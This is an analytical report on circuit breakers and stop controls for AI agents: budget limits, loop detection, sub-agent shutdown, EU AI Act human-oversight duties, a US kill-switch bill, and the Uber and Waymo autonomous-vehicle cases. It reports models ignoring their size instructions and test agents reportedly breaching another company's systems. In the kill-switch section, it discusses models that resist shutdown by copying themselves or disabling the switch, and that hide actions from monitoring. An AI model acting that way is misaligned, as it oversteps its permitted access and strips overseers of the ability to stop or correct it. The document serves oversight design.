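2. Reserve. The breaker adds this $0.42 to the money already spent and the money reserved for calls still running. If the total exceeds $100, it refuses the call. Otherwise it reserves the $0.42.
3. Call. The request goes to the model.
4. Settle. The answer turns out to be 1,000 tokens long, so the call cost $0.315. The breaker records that amount as spent and releases the other $0.105.

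The estimate has to be the highest possible cost, because a single call can cost far more than the average. In *Gemini CLI and absurd bills*, a complaint on Google's developer forum, Eric_Creative_Tech reports being charged $394 for one prompt.

The cost per step also rises as an agent works, because each call usually sends the whole conversation so far. In freeCodeCamp's example, the first step uses 100 tokens and the second 200. If that pattern continues, ten steps use 5,500 tokens in total and twenty use 21,000, nearly four times as many. An estimate based on the early steps would therefore be much too low for later ones.

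Simpler breakers leave out the reservation. Anhaia's sample code adds up the cost only after each call. freeCodeCamp's code checks the total before each call but does not estimate the next one, so an agent that has used 14,900 of its 15,000 tokens can still start a call that uses 10,000. A single agent can exceed its limit by at most one call.

With many agents working in parallel, the overshoot is much larger. Suppose 50 agents share a $100 budget, each call costs $2, and they have spent $98. If all 50 check the total at the same moment, each finds room for one more call, and together they bring the total to $198. If agents must reserve money before each call, the first reserves the last $2 and the breaker refuses the other 49. The breaker has to check the balance and reserve the money in one indivisible operation, or two agents can still claim the same $2.

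Reservations can also block calls that the budget could cover. Suppose the budget is $100 and each call might cost $2 but usually costs $0.50. Fifty running calls would reserve the whole budget but spend only about $25. A 51st worker should therefore wait for the others to settle, and the breaker should end its task only if there still isn't enough money. If a worker crashes before settling, its reservation never clears. Releasing the money automatically would be risky, since the supplier may have completed the call and charged for it.

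### Late billing data

Some breakers rely on the supplier's billing data instead of counting tokens themselves. If the data arrives late, the agent keeps spending in the meantime:

overshoot = rate of spending × delay

The GetOnStack case cost $47,000 over 11 days (264 hours), or about $178 an hour if the whole sum came from the loop and the rate was steady. At that rate, a $500 cap with live spending data would have stopped the agents after about 2.8 hours. If the data had been a day old, they would have spent another $4,272 before the breaker tripped.

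The weekly figures give a lower rate of about $110 an hour, based on the $18,400 spent in the fourth week. At that rate, the cap would have tripped after about four and a half hours, still a small fraction of 11 days.

A weekly cap of $500 would have tripped even earlier, in the second week, when the system cost $891. If the loop ran for the last 11 days of the four weeks, it had not started yet, and the higher cost may have come from more use. The stop might have been a false trip, but it would have made someone look at the system before the loop began.

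In an unverified post, the Reddit user procrastinator_eng reports that a forgotten loop and another long session cost about $6,000 in 26 hours, while Anthropic's dashboard, which lagged by several days, still showed a fraction of that. At that rate, about $231 an hour, a two-day delay would allow roughly $11,000 of further spending. Anhaia points out that each reply from Anthropic's models includes the number of tokens used, so the customer's own software can keep a running total without waiting for the bill.

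### Limits on steps, time and repetition

A budget breaker trips only after the agent has spent the whole budget, so designers often add limits that can trip sooner. The table compares several limits for the $437 loop, assuming that every call cost the same and that the calls were spread evenly over the eight hours Kelly gives. The step limit is three times the number of steps the agent planned, a rule from Kulkarni's *What Broke When We Let Agents Talk to Each Other*. The plan here is 2,400 steps, one to read each document and one to file its summary.

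| Limit | Where it trips | Spent by then |
|---|---|---|
| Three identical calls | Call 3 | $0.09 |
| $10 budget | About call 320 | $10 |
| Two hours | About call 3,500 | $109 |
| Three times the planned steps | Call 7,200 | $225 |
| Token quota, as actually happened | About call 14,000 | $437 |

The repetition limit trips first by far, but it catches only identical calls. Anhaia's detector turns each call's tool name and inputs into a short code, called a hash, and trips when the same code appears twice in a conversation. Anhaia says this would have caught the GetOnStack loop at the second round, when one agent repeated "effectively the same" request. But changing a single word changes the hash, and language models often reword their requests.

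The detector also trips on legitimate retries. For tools that an agent has good reason to call repeatedly, such as one that checks whether a job has finished, Anhaia suggests tripping on the third identical call instead of the second. He warns against switching the detector off to avoid these false trips.

A better check for repetition also compares what each call returned. A programming agent may run the same tests ten times while it fixes a bug, but if it edits the code each time and more tests pass, it is making progress. The agent that kept listing files got the same result every time and changed nothing. The Magicrails tool therefore also stops an agent if its recorded state, such as its memory and plan, has not changed for five steps. The designer has to leave clocks and step counters out of that record because they change even when the agent is stuck.

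Exploration is harder to judge, because a research agent may try twenty ideas that fail before one works. During that time its actions and results keep changing, but its best result doesn't improve. A monitor could allow a fixed number of attempts without improvement and then have a person decide whether to continue. The designer has to base that number on past tasks, since some good ideas need more attempts than others.

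Even a good repetition test would have missed part of CopilotKit's problem, because each round of review produced new findings and new code. The company's agents had to review each code change until seven reviewers found nothing wrong. With the new model, the reviewers kept finding problems, and one piece of work went through at least 13 rounds of fixes. Only a limit on the number of rounds, the time or the money would have stopped the process.

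A limit on the rate of spending catches fast loops early. Kelly's example is a limit of $50 an hour, which an agent spending $178 an hour would reach in 17 minutes. But the GetOnStack agents averaged only about $37 an hour in their third week, so this limit might not have tripped until the fourth. A rate limit works best combined with a limit on total spending.

### Limits outside the model

CopilotKit wrote its size rules as instructions to the model, such as to keep sub-agents small. The older model had followed them, but with Fable 5, sub-agents grew to between 1.3 and 1.9 megabytes of text, against a design limit of about 200 kilobytes. Ritter says the company then replaced the wording with numerical limits, including limits on sub-agents and on tokens per turn.

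Numbers may be clearer to a model than adjectives, but the next model might still ignore an instruction that contains a number. A circuit breaker enforces the limit in separate software that can refuse the call. CopilotKit noticed the problem after 12 hours because it was already counting turns and sub-agents, and a breaker could have used the same counts to stop the sessions automatically. Ritter says the company plans an automatic detector that would catch such a change within 15 minutes.

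### Stopping sub-agents

An agent can often start other agents to do parts of its task. If a breaker stops only the first agent, its sub-agents may keep running and spending. Engineers call these orphaned sub-agents. To stop the task completely, the breaker also has to stop every agent below the one that tripped it.

Designers can stop a chain of agents by passing a shutdown message down it, but the message won't get past an agent that has crashed. They can therefore also give each sub-agent an expiry time, after which it stops unless its parent renews its permission to run. If permissions last 60 seconds, the first level of sub-agents stops within a minute of losing its parent. The second level may take another minute, and the fifth may run for up to five minutes in total. At $10,000 an hour, the top of the range for the July 2025 recursion, those five minutes could cost about $830. If a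 central controller renews every permission directly, all levels stop within a minute.

The number of sub-agents needs its own limit. One CopilotKit session started 634 sub-agents. Anthropic lets sub-agents in Claude Code start further sub-agents but caps the chain at five levels. A cap on depth still allows a great many agents, because each one can start several others. If every agent starts three, five levels contain 363 sub-agents (3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243), and if every agent starts ten, they contain 111,110.

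A shared budget limits total spending no matter how many agents there are. When an agent starts a sub-agent, the breaker reserves part of the parent's remaining money for it, just as it does for a single call. The sub-agent can divide only that part among its own sub-agents, so the whole group can't spend more than the first agent had.

A list of running agents can also be wrong. A release note quoted by claudefa.st, a site about Claude Code, describes a bug that left a sub-agent marked "active" after a nested agent it had started was stopped. The opposite error would be more costly, because an agent listed as stopped could keep spending. Checking that new charges have stopped is more reliable than checking the list.

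### When the limit stops useful work

The Magicrails essay says that its tool would have cut the bill from $437 to $9.87, which matches the $10 budget in its sample settings. But the same budget would probably have stopped the real job too. If each useful step also cost three cents, 2,400 steps would cost about $75, and the agent would have reached the $10 limit after about 160 of the 1,200 documents. Reading legal documents probably costs more than listing file names, so the agent might have stopped even earlier.

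A budget of $70 would have stopped the job near its end, after about 1,120 documents. If the agent files each summary as it goes, someone can approve another $5 and let it finish. If it files everything at the end, the company loses the $70 of work and pays $75 to start again. Saving work regularly makes a false trip much cheaper. A designer can also reserve a little of the budget so that the agent can save its work and reach a safe state before it stops. Reaching a safe state also matters for the legal duty to be able to stop the system.

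Even so, a strict cap can be worth having. Suppose one run in 1,000 turns into a $22,000 loop like CopilotKit's. Without a cap, such loops add an average of $22 per run. If a cap wrongly stops one useful run in 50, and each costs $75 to repeat, those stops add an average of $1.50 per run. A cap is harder to justify when the interrupted work is urgent or the agent can't safely repeat it.

### Warnings, pauses and hard stops

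A warning leaves the decision to a person, and the agent keeps spending until that person acts. If an agent spending $178 an hour reaches its limit at 11 p.m. on Friday and nobody reads the warning until 9 a.m. on Monday, it spends another $10,324. A pause holds the task until a person approves more money, so spending stops, but useful work may also wait all weekend. A hard stop ends the task, and someone has to start it again.

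Companies can combine warnings, pauses and hard stops. ZenML's summary proposes a warning at 80% of the daily budget and automatic suspension near the limit. After an incident in which agents kept passing work to one another, Kulkarni's team changed its cost alerts to automatic pauses when a task reaches twice its estimated cost. A pause suits long tasks that can resume where they left off, while a hard stop is safer if nobody can check the agent's work.

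The person deciding whether to approve more money also needs to know what the agent has achieved so far. "$200 spent, 1,150 of 1,200 documents filed" is a good reason to let it continue, whereas "$200 spent, no documents filed" suggests stopping it. If the message gives only the amount spent, the person may approve every request out of habit.

### Supplier limits and who pays

Suppliers offer some spending controls, but the controls differ in what they measure and how quickly they act. The Magicrails essay describes OpenAI's spending limits and Anthropic's budget alerts as covering a whole account and sometimes acting hours late. An account-wide limit also doesn't separate a runaway agent's spending from the rest of the company's, so when it trips, it may stop all the work on the account.

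Claude Code's spending controls depend on the type of account. Anthropic gives each member of a Teams or Enterprise plan an allowance that renews on five-hour and weekly cycles. Individual subscribers must track their own spending on extra usage. A renewing allowance works as a rate limit, so a forgotten loop can resume when the next period begins. An account that automatically buys more credit when its balance runs low has no cap unless the customer also limits those purchases.

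Some limits apply to one person or one task. Vaughan reports that Codex CLI has an enforced token budget as of version 0.142.0. Uber reportedly used up its 2026 AI coding budget in four months. It then imposed a hard cap of $1,500 a month on each engineer, according to an earlier article by Vaughan (2026). A loop that costs $178 an hour would use up that allowance in about eight and a half hours. The cap limits Uber's loss, but the engineer might then lose access for the rest of the month. Amazon reportedly spent $500 million on AI in one month after giving staff access without usage caps (Fortune, 2026).

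When a circuit breaker fails to stop an agent, a customer who buys usage by the token usually pays for the extra usage. In *Why do subagents get stuck in summary loops?*, a discussion on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a user reports stopping an agent by hand after it had used more than 100 million tokens. The company refused a refund, even though the user blamed a bug. With a fixed-price plan, the supplier can bear much of the cost, as Anthropic did with the user on the $200 plan. Anthropic responded with weekly limits, which it expected to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers.

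Suppliers sometimes give refunds. NineTwoThree's *The Slot Machine That Codes* cites reports that Claude Code agents started sub-agents in an endless loop on 2 June 2026, used up customers' token quotas within minutes and led Anthropic to issue emergency refunds. On 15 June, a user filed another report of infinite recursion.

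## The duty to be able to stop under the EU AI Act

A company that puts a budget breaker on an agent is mainly protecting its own money. When an AI system decides who gets a loan or a job, a fault harms other people. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, will require that a person can stop such a system.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 applies only to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Some are high-risk because of their purpose, such as hiring, marking exams, border control or credit scoring. Others are part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device or a lift. The system that summarises letters for the insurer in the earlier example is probably not high-risk, but a system that set prices for its life insurance would be.

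The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their purpose, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, shows that the Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14.

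Companies can show that they meet the Act by following a harmonised standard, a technical standard that the Commission has requested and approved for this purpose. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been working on one that covers human oversight, prEN 18229-1. It was still a draft in November 2025, when the Commission proposed the postponement partly because the standards were late. Without a finished standard, companies have to work from the general wording of the article.

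The provider has most of the duties. Before selling a system, it must identify oversight measures that suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. It builds some of these measures into the system, where technically feasible, and leaves others for the deployer to carry out. For a credit-scoring system, the provider might build in a stop button and a screen that shows the reasons for each score, and tell the bank to keep a trained credit officer on call.

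These measures must enable the people who oversee the system to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- (b) remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a system's output, which is called automation bias;
- (c) interpret the output correctly;
- (d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
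- (e) intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Point (d) concerns individual decisions, while point (e) concerns the system as a whole. A credit officer who overrides one refusal under point (d) leaves the system running for everyone else. The article does not set a time limit for halting the system or specify who may restart it.

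The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. A deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities. The default here is not to act, whereas a system with a stop button carries on until somebody presses it.

### Whether an automatic breaker is enough

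Points (a) to (e) describe what people must be able to do, so a circuit breaker that only trips by itself does not meet the duty, even though it is built into the system and halts it faster than any person could. Such a breaker also reacts only to the quantity it measures. If a credit officer notices that the system is refusing everyone from one town, and the breaker counts only server errors, the officer needs another way to stop the system.

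Adding a manual trip brings the breaker much closer to meeting point (e). A provider could, for example, connect a stop button to the Resilience4j state that refuses every call. The credit officer would still need a separate tool for point (d), because a breaker blocks all decisions and cannot change an individual one.

A stop button without a breaker might satisfy the wording of point (e) and still work badly, because somebody has to be there to press it. If a bank's system decides 50 loan applications an hour, day and night, a fault that nobody notices over a weekend can affect about 3,000 decisions. A breaker can stop the system until a person is available and alert that person to the fault.

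Several other articles of the Act bear on automatic stops.

| Article | Who must act | Main requirement | How a breaker can help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | The system automatically records events throughout its lifetime | Records each trip and the measurements behind it |
| 14 | Provider | People can monitor, override and stop the system | Holds the system until a person decides |
| 15 | Provider | The system withstands errors and faults, for example through backup or fail-safe plans | Switches to the fallback |
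| 26 | Deployer | Competent people oversee the system, and the deployer suspends its use if it may present a risk | Blocks decisions at once and supplies evidence of a fault |

An automatic stop fits most easily under Article 15, because a fail-safe plan can work without a person. However, the article mentions such plans only as one way to make a system robust, so a provider may choose a different method.

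Article 26 requires the deployer to suspend use when it has reason to think that the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions. The deployer must then inform the provider and the market surveillance authority. A single trip does not always give such a reason, since it may be a false alarm. But a bank that reset its breaker five times in a week without investigating would find it hard to argue that it had no reason for concern. Its logs, which deployers generally have to keep for at least six months, would also be evidence against it.

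### A credit-scoring system that stops

Suppose the bank buys its credit-scoring system from a software company. The software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The system normally refuses 40% of applicants. About 15% of applicants are self-employed, and the system refuses them at the same rate as everyone else.

At 6 p.m. on Friday, a company that supplies income data changes its file format, which leaves the income field blank for every self-employed applicant. The system reads a blank as zero and refuses them all. No call returns an error, so a breaker that counts errors would not trip.

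The bank has a breaker that checks the last 200 applications and trips when ten of them have no income figure. Usually about two do. The fault adds roughly three more for every 20 applications, so the breaker trips at about the 53rd application, shortly after 7 p.m. By then the system has refused about eight self-employed people, five of whom would normally have received a loan.

1. Stop. The breaker blocks all new scores. It does not test the system on live applications after a cooldown, because a failed test would mean another wrong refusal. It stays open until a person closes it.
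2. Pending decisions. New applications go into a queue. The bank sends out its decisions at 8 a.m. each day, so the eight refusals have not left the building, and the breaker holds them along with Friday evening's other decisions.
3. Messages. The credit officer on call receives an alert with the number of blank fields, the usual number and a list of the applications concerned. Applicants in the queue receive a message that their decision will take longer.
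4. Override. The officer sees that nearly all the blanks belong to self-employed people. She cancels the eight refusals, which is the ability in point (d), and keeps the system stopped, which is the ability in point (e).
5. Report. The bank tells the provider, since other banks may have the same fault. It also decides whether the fault may endanger fundamental rights. If so, Article 26 requires the bank to suspend use and inform the authority.
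6. Restart. After the data company corrects the file, the bank runs 100 old applications through the system, half of them from self-employed people, and compares the results with the correct ones. If they match, the officer restarts the system.
7. Record. The log shows when the breaker tripped, the measurement and the threshold, the version of the system, the decisions held, the people alerted, and who restarted it and why.

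Article 14 does not specify who may restart the system, so the bank needs its own rule. The sales manager would be a poor choice, because he loses business during every hour of downtime. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applicants can also generally challenge a fully automated loan refusal by asking for a person to review it.

The breaker might not have detected the fault if it had tracked the share of refusals instead, which would rise from 40% to 49%. With 200 decisions, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so a threshold three standard errors above normal would be 50.4%. The breaker would then trip only when chance pushed the share above that threshold. Counting blank fields works better here, but only because somebody foresaw that income data might go missing. It can also trip the breaker when nothing is broken, for example during a campaign aimed at students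 with no income to report.

Staff cannot decide all the queued applications by hand. If the repair takes until 9 a.m. on Monday, about 3,100 will be waiting, and a credit officer who handles six an hour would need about 517 hours, or 65 working days, to decide them. The breaker stops all decisions because it cannot detect how far the fault extends. Once the officer on call has confirmed that the fault affects only applications with no income figure, she can let the system decide the rest. Staff then have about 500 applications to decide, which is roughly ten days' work for one person.

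### Halting a process and reaching a safe state

The Act does not define a safe state. A lift that stops between floors has halted, but its passengers are stuck. A better safe state is a lift standing at a floor with its doors open. Halting the bank's system at 7 p.m. protected the next applicants but not the eight people it had already refused. They were safe only because the bank held its decisions overnight. If the bank had sent each decision immediately, the officer would have had to write to all eight, and some might already have taken a more expensive loan elsewhere.

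Delaying an action in this way gives people time to reverse it, but makes the service slower. If the bank sent approvals at once and held only refusals, it would be exposed to the opposite fault, in which the system approves people who cannot repay. A loan is harder to take back once the customer has spent it.

Agents make a safe state harder to reach because they act through other software. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on agents in August 2026. Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, quotes its recommendation that organisations should "always be able to 'pull the plug'" and halt agents immediately. The NCSC adds that, besides stopping the AI process, organisations may need to cut the agent's network access and its connection to the model.

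After an agent's process stops, sub-agents it started and jobs it scheduled may still run. Its login may also remain valid, which is one reason the NCSC recommends giving each agent its own identity and credentials that expire quickly. With separate identities, staff can also tell which agent did what and switch off only that one.

Even an agent that can only read may have triggered actions on other systems. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, points out that fetching a web page can confirm a request or start a password reset. Such an agent can also leak private data in the web addresses it visits. For such agents, cutting network access matters more than removing permission to write files.

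Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a synthesis of research and practice by an international group of experts, includes interruptibility among its principles for managing agents. This means that people can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent cannot tamper with the controls. Responsibility for halting the agent and, when necessary, reversing its effects lies with whoever controls the environment in which it runs, which may be the deployer, the platform operator or both.

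Singapore AISI describes a method from Google Cloud that groups an agent's actions so that software can undo each group as a unit. For the travel agent in the earlier example, the flight and the hotel would form one group. If the breaker trips after the agent has paid for the flight, separate software cancels the flight, provided the airline allows it. Software cannot recall an email that someone has already read, so an agent that sends email needs an approval or a delay before sending.

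Stopping an agent immediately can be unsafe. Cutting its network connection in the middle of a booking prevents it from doing more harm, but also from cancelling the flight. Letting the agent undo its actions first is risky because the agent itself may be the problem. It is safer to cut the connection immediately and have other software or a person reverse the agent's actions, using a record kept outside the agent's reach.

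Some faults do not justify a complete halt. IBM's AGENTSAFE framework, also among the examples in the Consensus, first limits how often an agent may call its tools, then isolates sensitive resources, and uses a permanent kill switch only in critical cases. Slowing an agent down limits the damage while someone investigates, and causes less disruption if the alarm was false. But slowing is not enough when an agent is transferring money to the wrong account, because the transfers would continue.

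The NCSC's advice and the Singapore Consensus are not law, but they give a provider a more detailed idea than Article 14 does of what halting "in a safe state" could involve. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* dates the NCSC's advice to 20 August, and the NCSC is preparing formal guidance to replace it. The part of the Consensus on agents describes its findings as exploratory.

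### Whether people can do this job

Article 14 depends on people who notice faults and act on them, and automation bias makes both less likely. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave volunteers a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that was usually but not always right. They did worse at monitoring than the volunteers without it, missing events that the aid failed to point out. They also followed its wrong advice when reliable instruments contradicted it.

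A circuit breaker can cause the first of these errors. If the breaker has not tripped, the credit officer may assume that the system is working properly and stop looking at its decisions. A fault that the breaker misses could then last longer than it would have without a breaker. The bank can check for this by planting a few faulty test applications that the breaker does not detect and recording whether anyone notices.

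Point (b) of Article 14 relies on overseers being aware of automation bias, but awareness may not help much. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed the research and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent this bias. They found it in experts as well as beginners, and in teams as well as individuals. This also casts some doubt on the rule that two people must confirm a remote identification, since both may trust the same wrong match.

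Agents add another difficulty because they can ask for approval many times an hour. Singapore AISI reports that two AI companies, Perplexity and Anthropic, told the US government's standards institute that users get used to these requests and start to approve them without reading. Companies that sell agents have an interest in fewer interruptions, so their testimony is not neutral, but it fits the older experiments. Google DeepMind's researchers expect attackers to exploit this habit by flooding a reviewer with requests or by giving a harmful action a harmless-looking summary.

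In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, a review of 41 policies, Green (2022) concludes more broadly that people mostly cannot provide the oversight such policies expect of them. The policies then do harm, because they make a faulty system look acceptable and let its makers shift the blame to the person overseeing it. In the bank's case, the credit officer could be blamed for refusals that she had no realistic chance of catching.

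Defenders of Article 14 can reply that it requires more than a person's presence. The provider has to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This answers part of Green's objection, because an officer with the authority to stop the system and a screen that shows its reasons is in a better position than one who can only click "approve". But neither article requires anyone to measure how many faults the officer catches.

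A second reply is to ask people for fewer decisions and choose those more carefully. Microsoft argues for sending only uncertain or high-impact actions to a reviewer. In the credit example, about one in eleven decisions in the hour before the breaker tripped was wrong. An officer who reviews those decisions will soon find an error, and is more likely to stay attentive than one who reads thousands of correct decisions. One person can still answer only a limited number of alerts.

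Anthropic's measurements, which the Singapore Consensus also cites, suggest that experienced users approve more actions automatically but interrupt the agent more often. With experience, people may therefore shift from checking each output towards using the ability in point (e). The measurements do not establish that they interrupt at the right moments, and people who chose to use an agent may be more alert than staff whose employer assigned them to watch one.

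Green proposes that before an organisation starts using an algorithm, it should have to justify using one and show evidence that its form of oversight works. A bank could produce such evidence by planting faults and counting how many its officers catch. If they catch 19 out of 20 in a trial, the bank has a case for relying on them. If they catch five, it needs better automatic checks or fewer automatic decisions.

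### The American kill-switch bill

In the United States, a bill before Congress would let the government order a stop. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, would require the largest AI companies to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off individual users or all of them, and shut the model down. It would cover companies that sell access to a model and earn at least $500 million a year from it, if the computing power used to develop the model would cost more than $100 million.

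Article 14 leaves stopping a system to the people who oversee it. Under the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a stop after determining that a serious incident had occurred and consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Serious incidents include unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage, interference with a lawful order to shut down, and a model hiding its actions from monitoring. A company that disobeyed an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

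The bill sets thresholds but does not create a circuit breaker, because an official would still have to decide to act. The damage threshold could also be slow to apply, since estimating economic losses may take weeks. The other conditions could be met sooner, because a model may resist a shutdown before it has hurt anyone. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of the NCSC, said of recent incidents that relying on detection after the fact "will not be enough". An automatic stop inside the company could act in the hours before an official decided, but the bill would not expressly require one.

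According to a statement from Rep. Lieu's office, supporters of the bill argue that no existing law guarantees that the companies with the most powerful models can actually shut them down. They cited the breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents in July 2026 as evidence that such a law is needed. Yet the bill might not have applied to that breach, because it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and the agents were taking part in an evaluation. A lawyer could argue that testing is no longer structured once it reaches another company's systems, but the bill does not settle this.

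Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* raises the practical objection that capable models may resist a shutdown by copying themselves elsewhere or disabling the switch. The Singapore Consensus therefore recommends placing the controls outside the agent's reach. The US bill would require the ability to shut down but leave the design to later rules and voluntary standards.

A forced shutdown would also stop every service that depends on the model. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports concerns about business continuity. The bill would partly address these concerns by requiring the Secretary, when writing the general rules, to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and milder measures, such as slowing a model down or moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. For an emergency order,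 the bill requires only that the action be proportionate to the incident. It does not expressly require the Secretary to weigh the harm the stop would do.

A mistaken order could last a week or longer. The AI company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would then have five days to answer. The order would stay in force during this time, and a failure to answer would count as a refusal. The company might then still have to wait for a court. If the bank's credit-scoring system ran on the model, about 8,400 applications would arrive in those seven days. The bank could not use the bill's appeal procedure, because only the AI company may file a petition. The bill also provides no compensation for customers.

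## Self-driving cars that stopped too late or waited too long

A bank can hold loan applications in a queue while its scoring system is down, but a self-driving car that stops too late may hit someone, and one that stops in the wrong place blocks the road. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, failed to stop in time and killed a pedestrian. In December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis blocked roads during a power cut in San Francisco, some of them while waiting for a person to respond.

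### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving software hit a 49-year-old woman at 39 mph as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

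| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | The software saw no conflict with the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | It assumed that the object was standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, by turns | It predicted no movement, or movement along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | It again predicted no movement, then movement along the next lane |
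| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | It planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | It recognised an emergency and held back the brakes |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | It sounded an alarm and started a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | The safety driver took the steering wheel |

The sensors had detected the woman 4.4 seconds before the software recognised an emergency. Whenever the software changed how it classified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was walking across the road. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its safety drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing this way.

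### One second without brakes

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.71 g) or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software held back the brakes for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the safety driver could take over.

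Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because it was worried about false alarms, which would make the car brake hard for no reason. Braking like this can cause a crash if another car is following closely. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, other vehicles ran into the back of Uber's test cars 25 times, although the NTSB does not say how many of these collisions followed a sudden stop.

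After the second had passed, the software braked up to its limits if that would still prevent the collision. If not, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually. It never braked hard just to make an impact less severe.

These rules worked badly together. An emergency, by definition, already called for harder braking than the software allowed. After the one-second delay, the car was about 19 metres closer and needed to brake even harder to stop in time. Unless the hazard moved away or the software found a way round it, the delay practically guaranteed that the car would not brake hard. Uber's software would brake at once for a moderate hazard but delay braking for a severe one. Uber had chosen this setting to avoid false trips, but it caused the system to fail to trip when it should have.

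The delay was not the only cause. By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the emergency began and needed about 27 metres to stop at 0.71 g. Braking at once, within the limits on deceleration and on how fast the braking could build up, would have lowered the impact speed from 39 mph to between 31 and 35 mph. The build-up limit explains much of why the reduction is so small. With the higher build-up limit that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph. To avoid hitting the woman, the software would have had to recognise the danger earlier.

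Stopping would have kept the pedestrian safe, though with some risk of a collision from behind. The car could not stop in 1.2 seconds, but a slower impact would still have been less dangerous. Uber's rules did not account for this once a collision had become unavoidable.

### The safety driver as fallback

Uber relied on the safety driver to handle whatever its software could not, but the software did not alert her when the one-second delay began. It sounded an alarm 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to react. She was streaming a television show on her phone and had looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond and prevent the crash.

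The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and also faulted Uber for doing too little about automation bias. About five months before the crash, Uber had started putting one person in each car instead of two. It filmed its drivers but rarely reviewed the videos.

Uber also switched off a second fallback, the Volvo's own automatic emergency brakes, whenever its software was driving. It did so because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the car had no rule for choosing between conflicting brake commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with the emergency brakes on. The car missed her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

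### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all its road tests the next day, and Arizona's governor suspended its testing there a week later. By the time Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh in December 2018, it had shortened the one-second delay in steps and then removed it. The software now braked as hard as it was allowed to even if that would only soften an impact, and the braking could build up four times as fast. It kept an object's earlier positions when the classification changed, and it accounted for the possibility that people would cross outside crosswalks. Volvo's emergency braking system stayed switched on. Each car carried two people again, and a chime sounded when the one in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

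In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the woman. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay. That report is weak evidence that the delay was never useful, because Uber was by then testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, where false alarms may be rarer and do less harm than at 45 mph.

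### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

The San Francisco power cut began at 1:09 p.m. on 20 December 2025 and peaked two hours later, according to the trade publication Smart Cities Dive. A substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers, nearly a third of the city, and traffic lights went dark across San Francisco.

Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars treat an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that they can go. Waymo introduced these checks out of caution when it had few cars on the road, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. That Saturday its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 unlit lights, but they sent so many requests at once that staff fell behind, and cars waited in traffic for answers.

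City officials counted more than 1,500 stalled cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes the stalls as lasting two minutes or more. Officials must have counted some cars more than once, because Waymo had only about 1,000 in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo objected in a filing with the state regulator that the total also includes stops for other reasons, such as ordinary congestion. The total therefore does not show how many cars were waiting for an answer.

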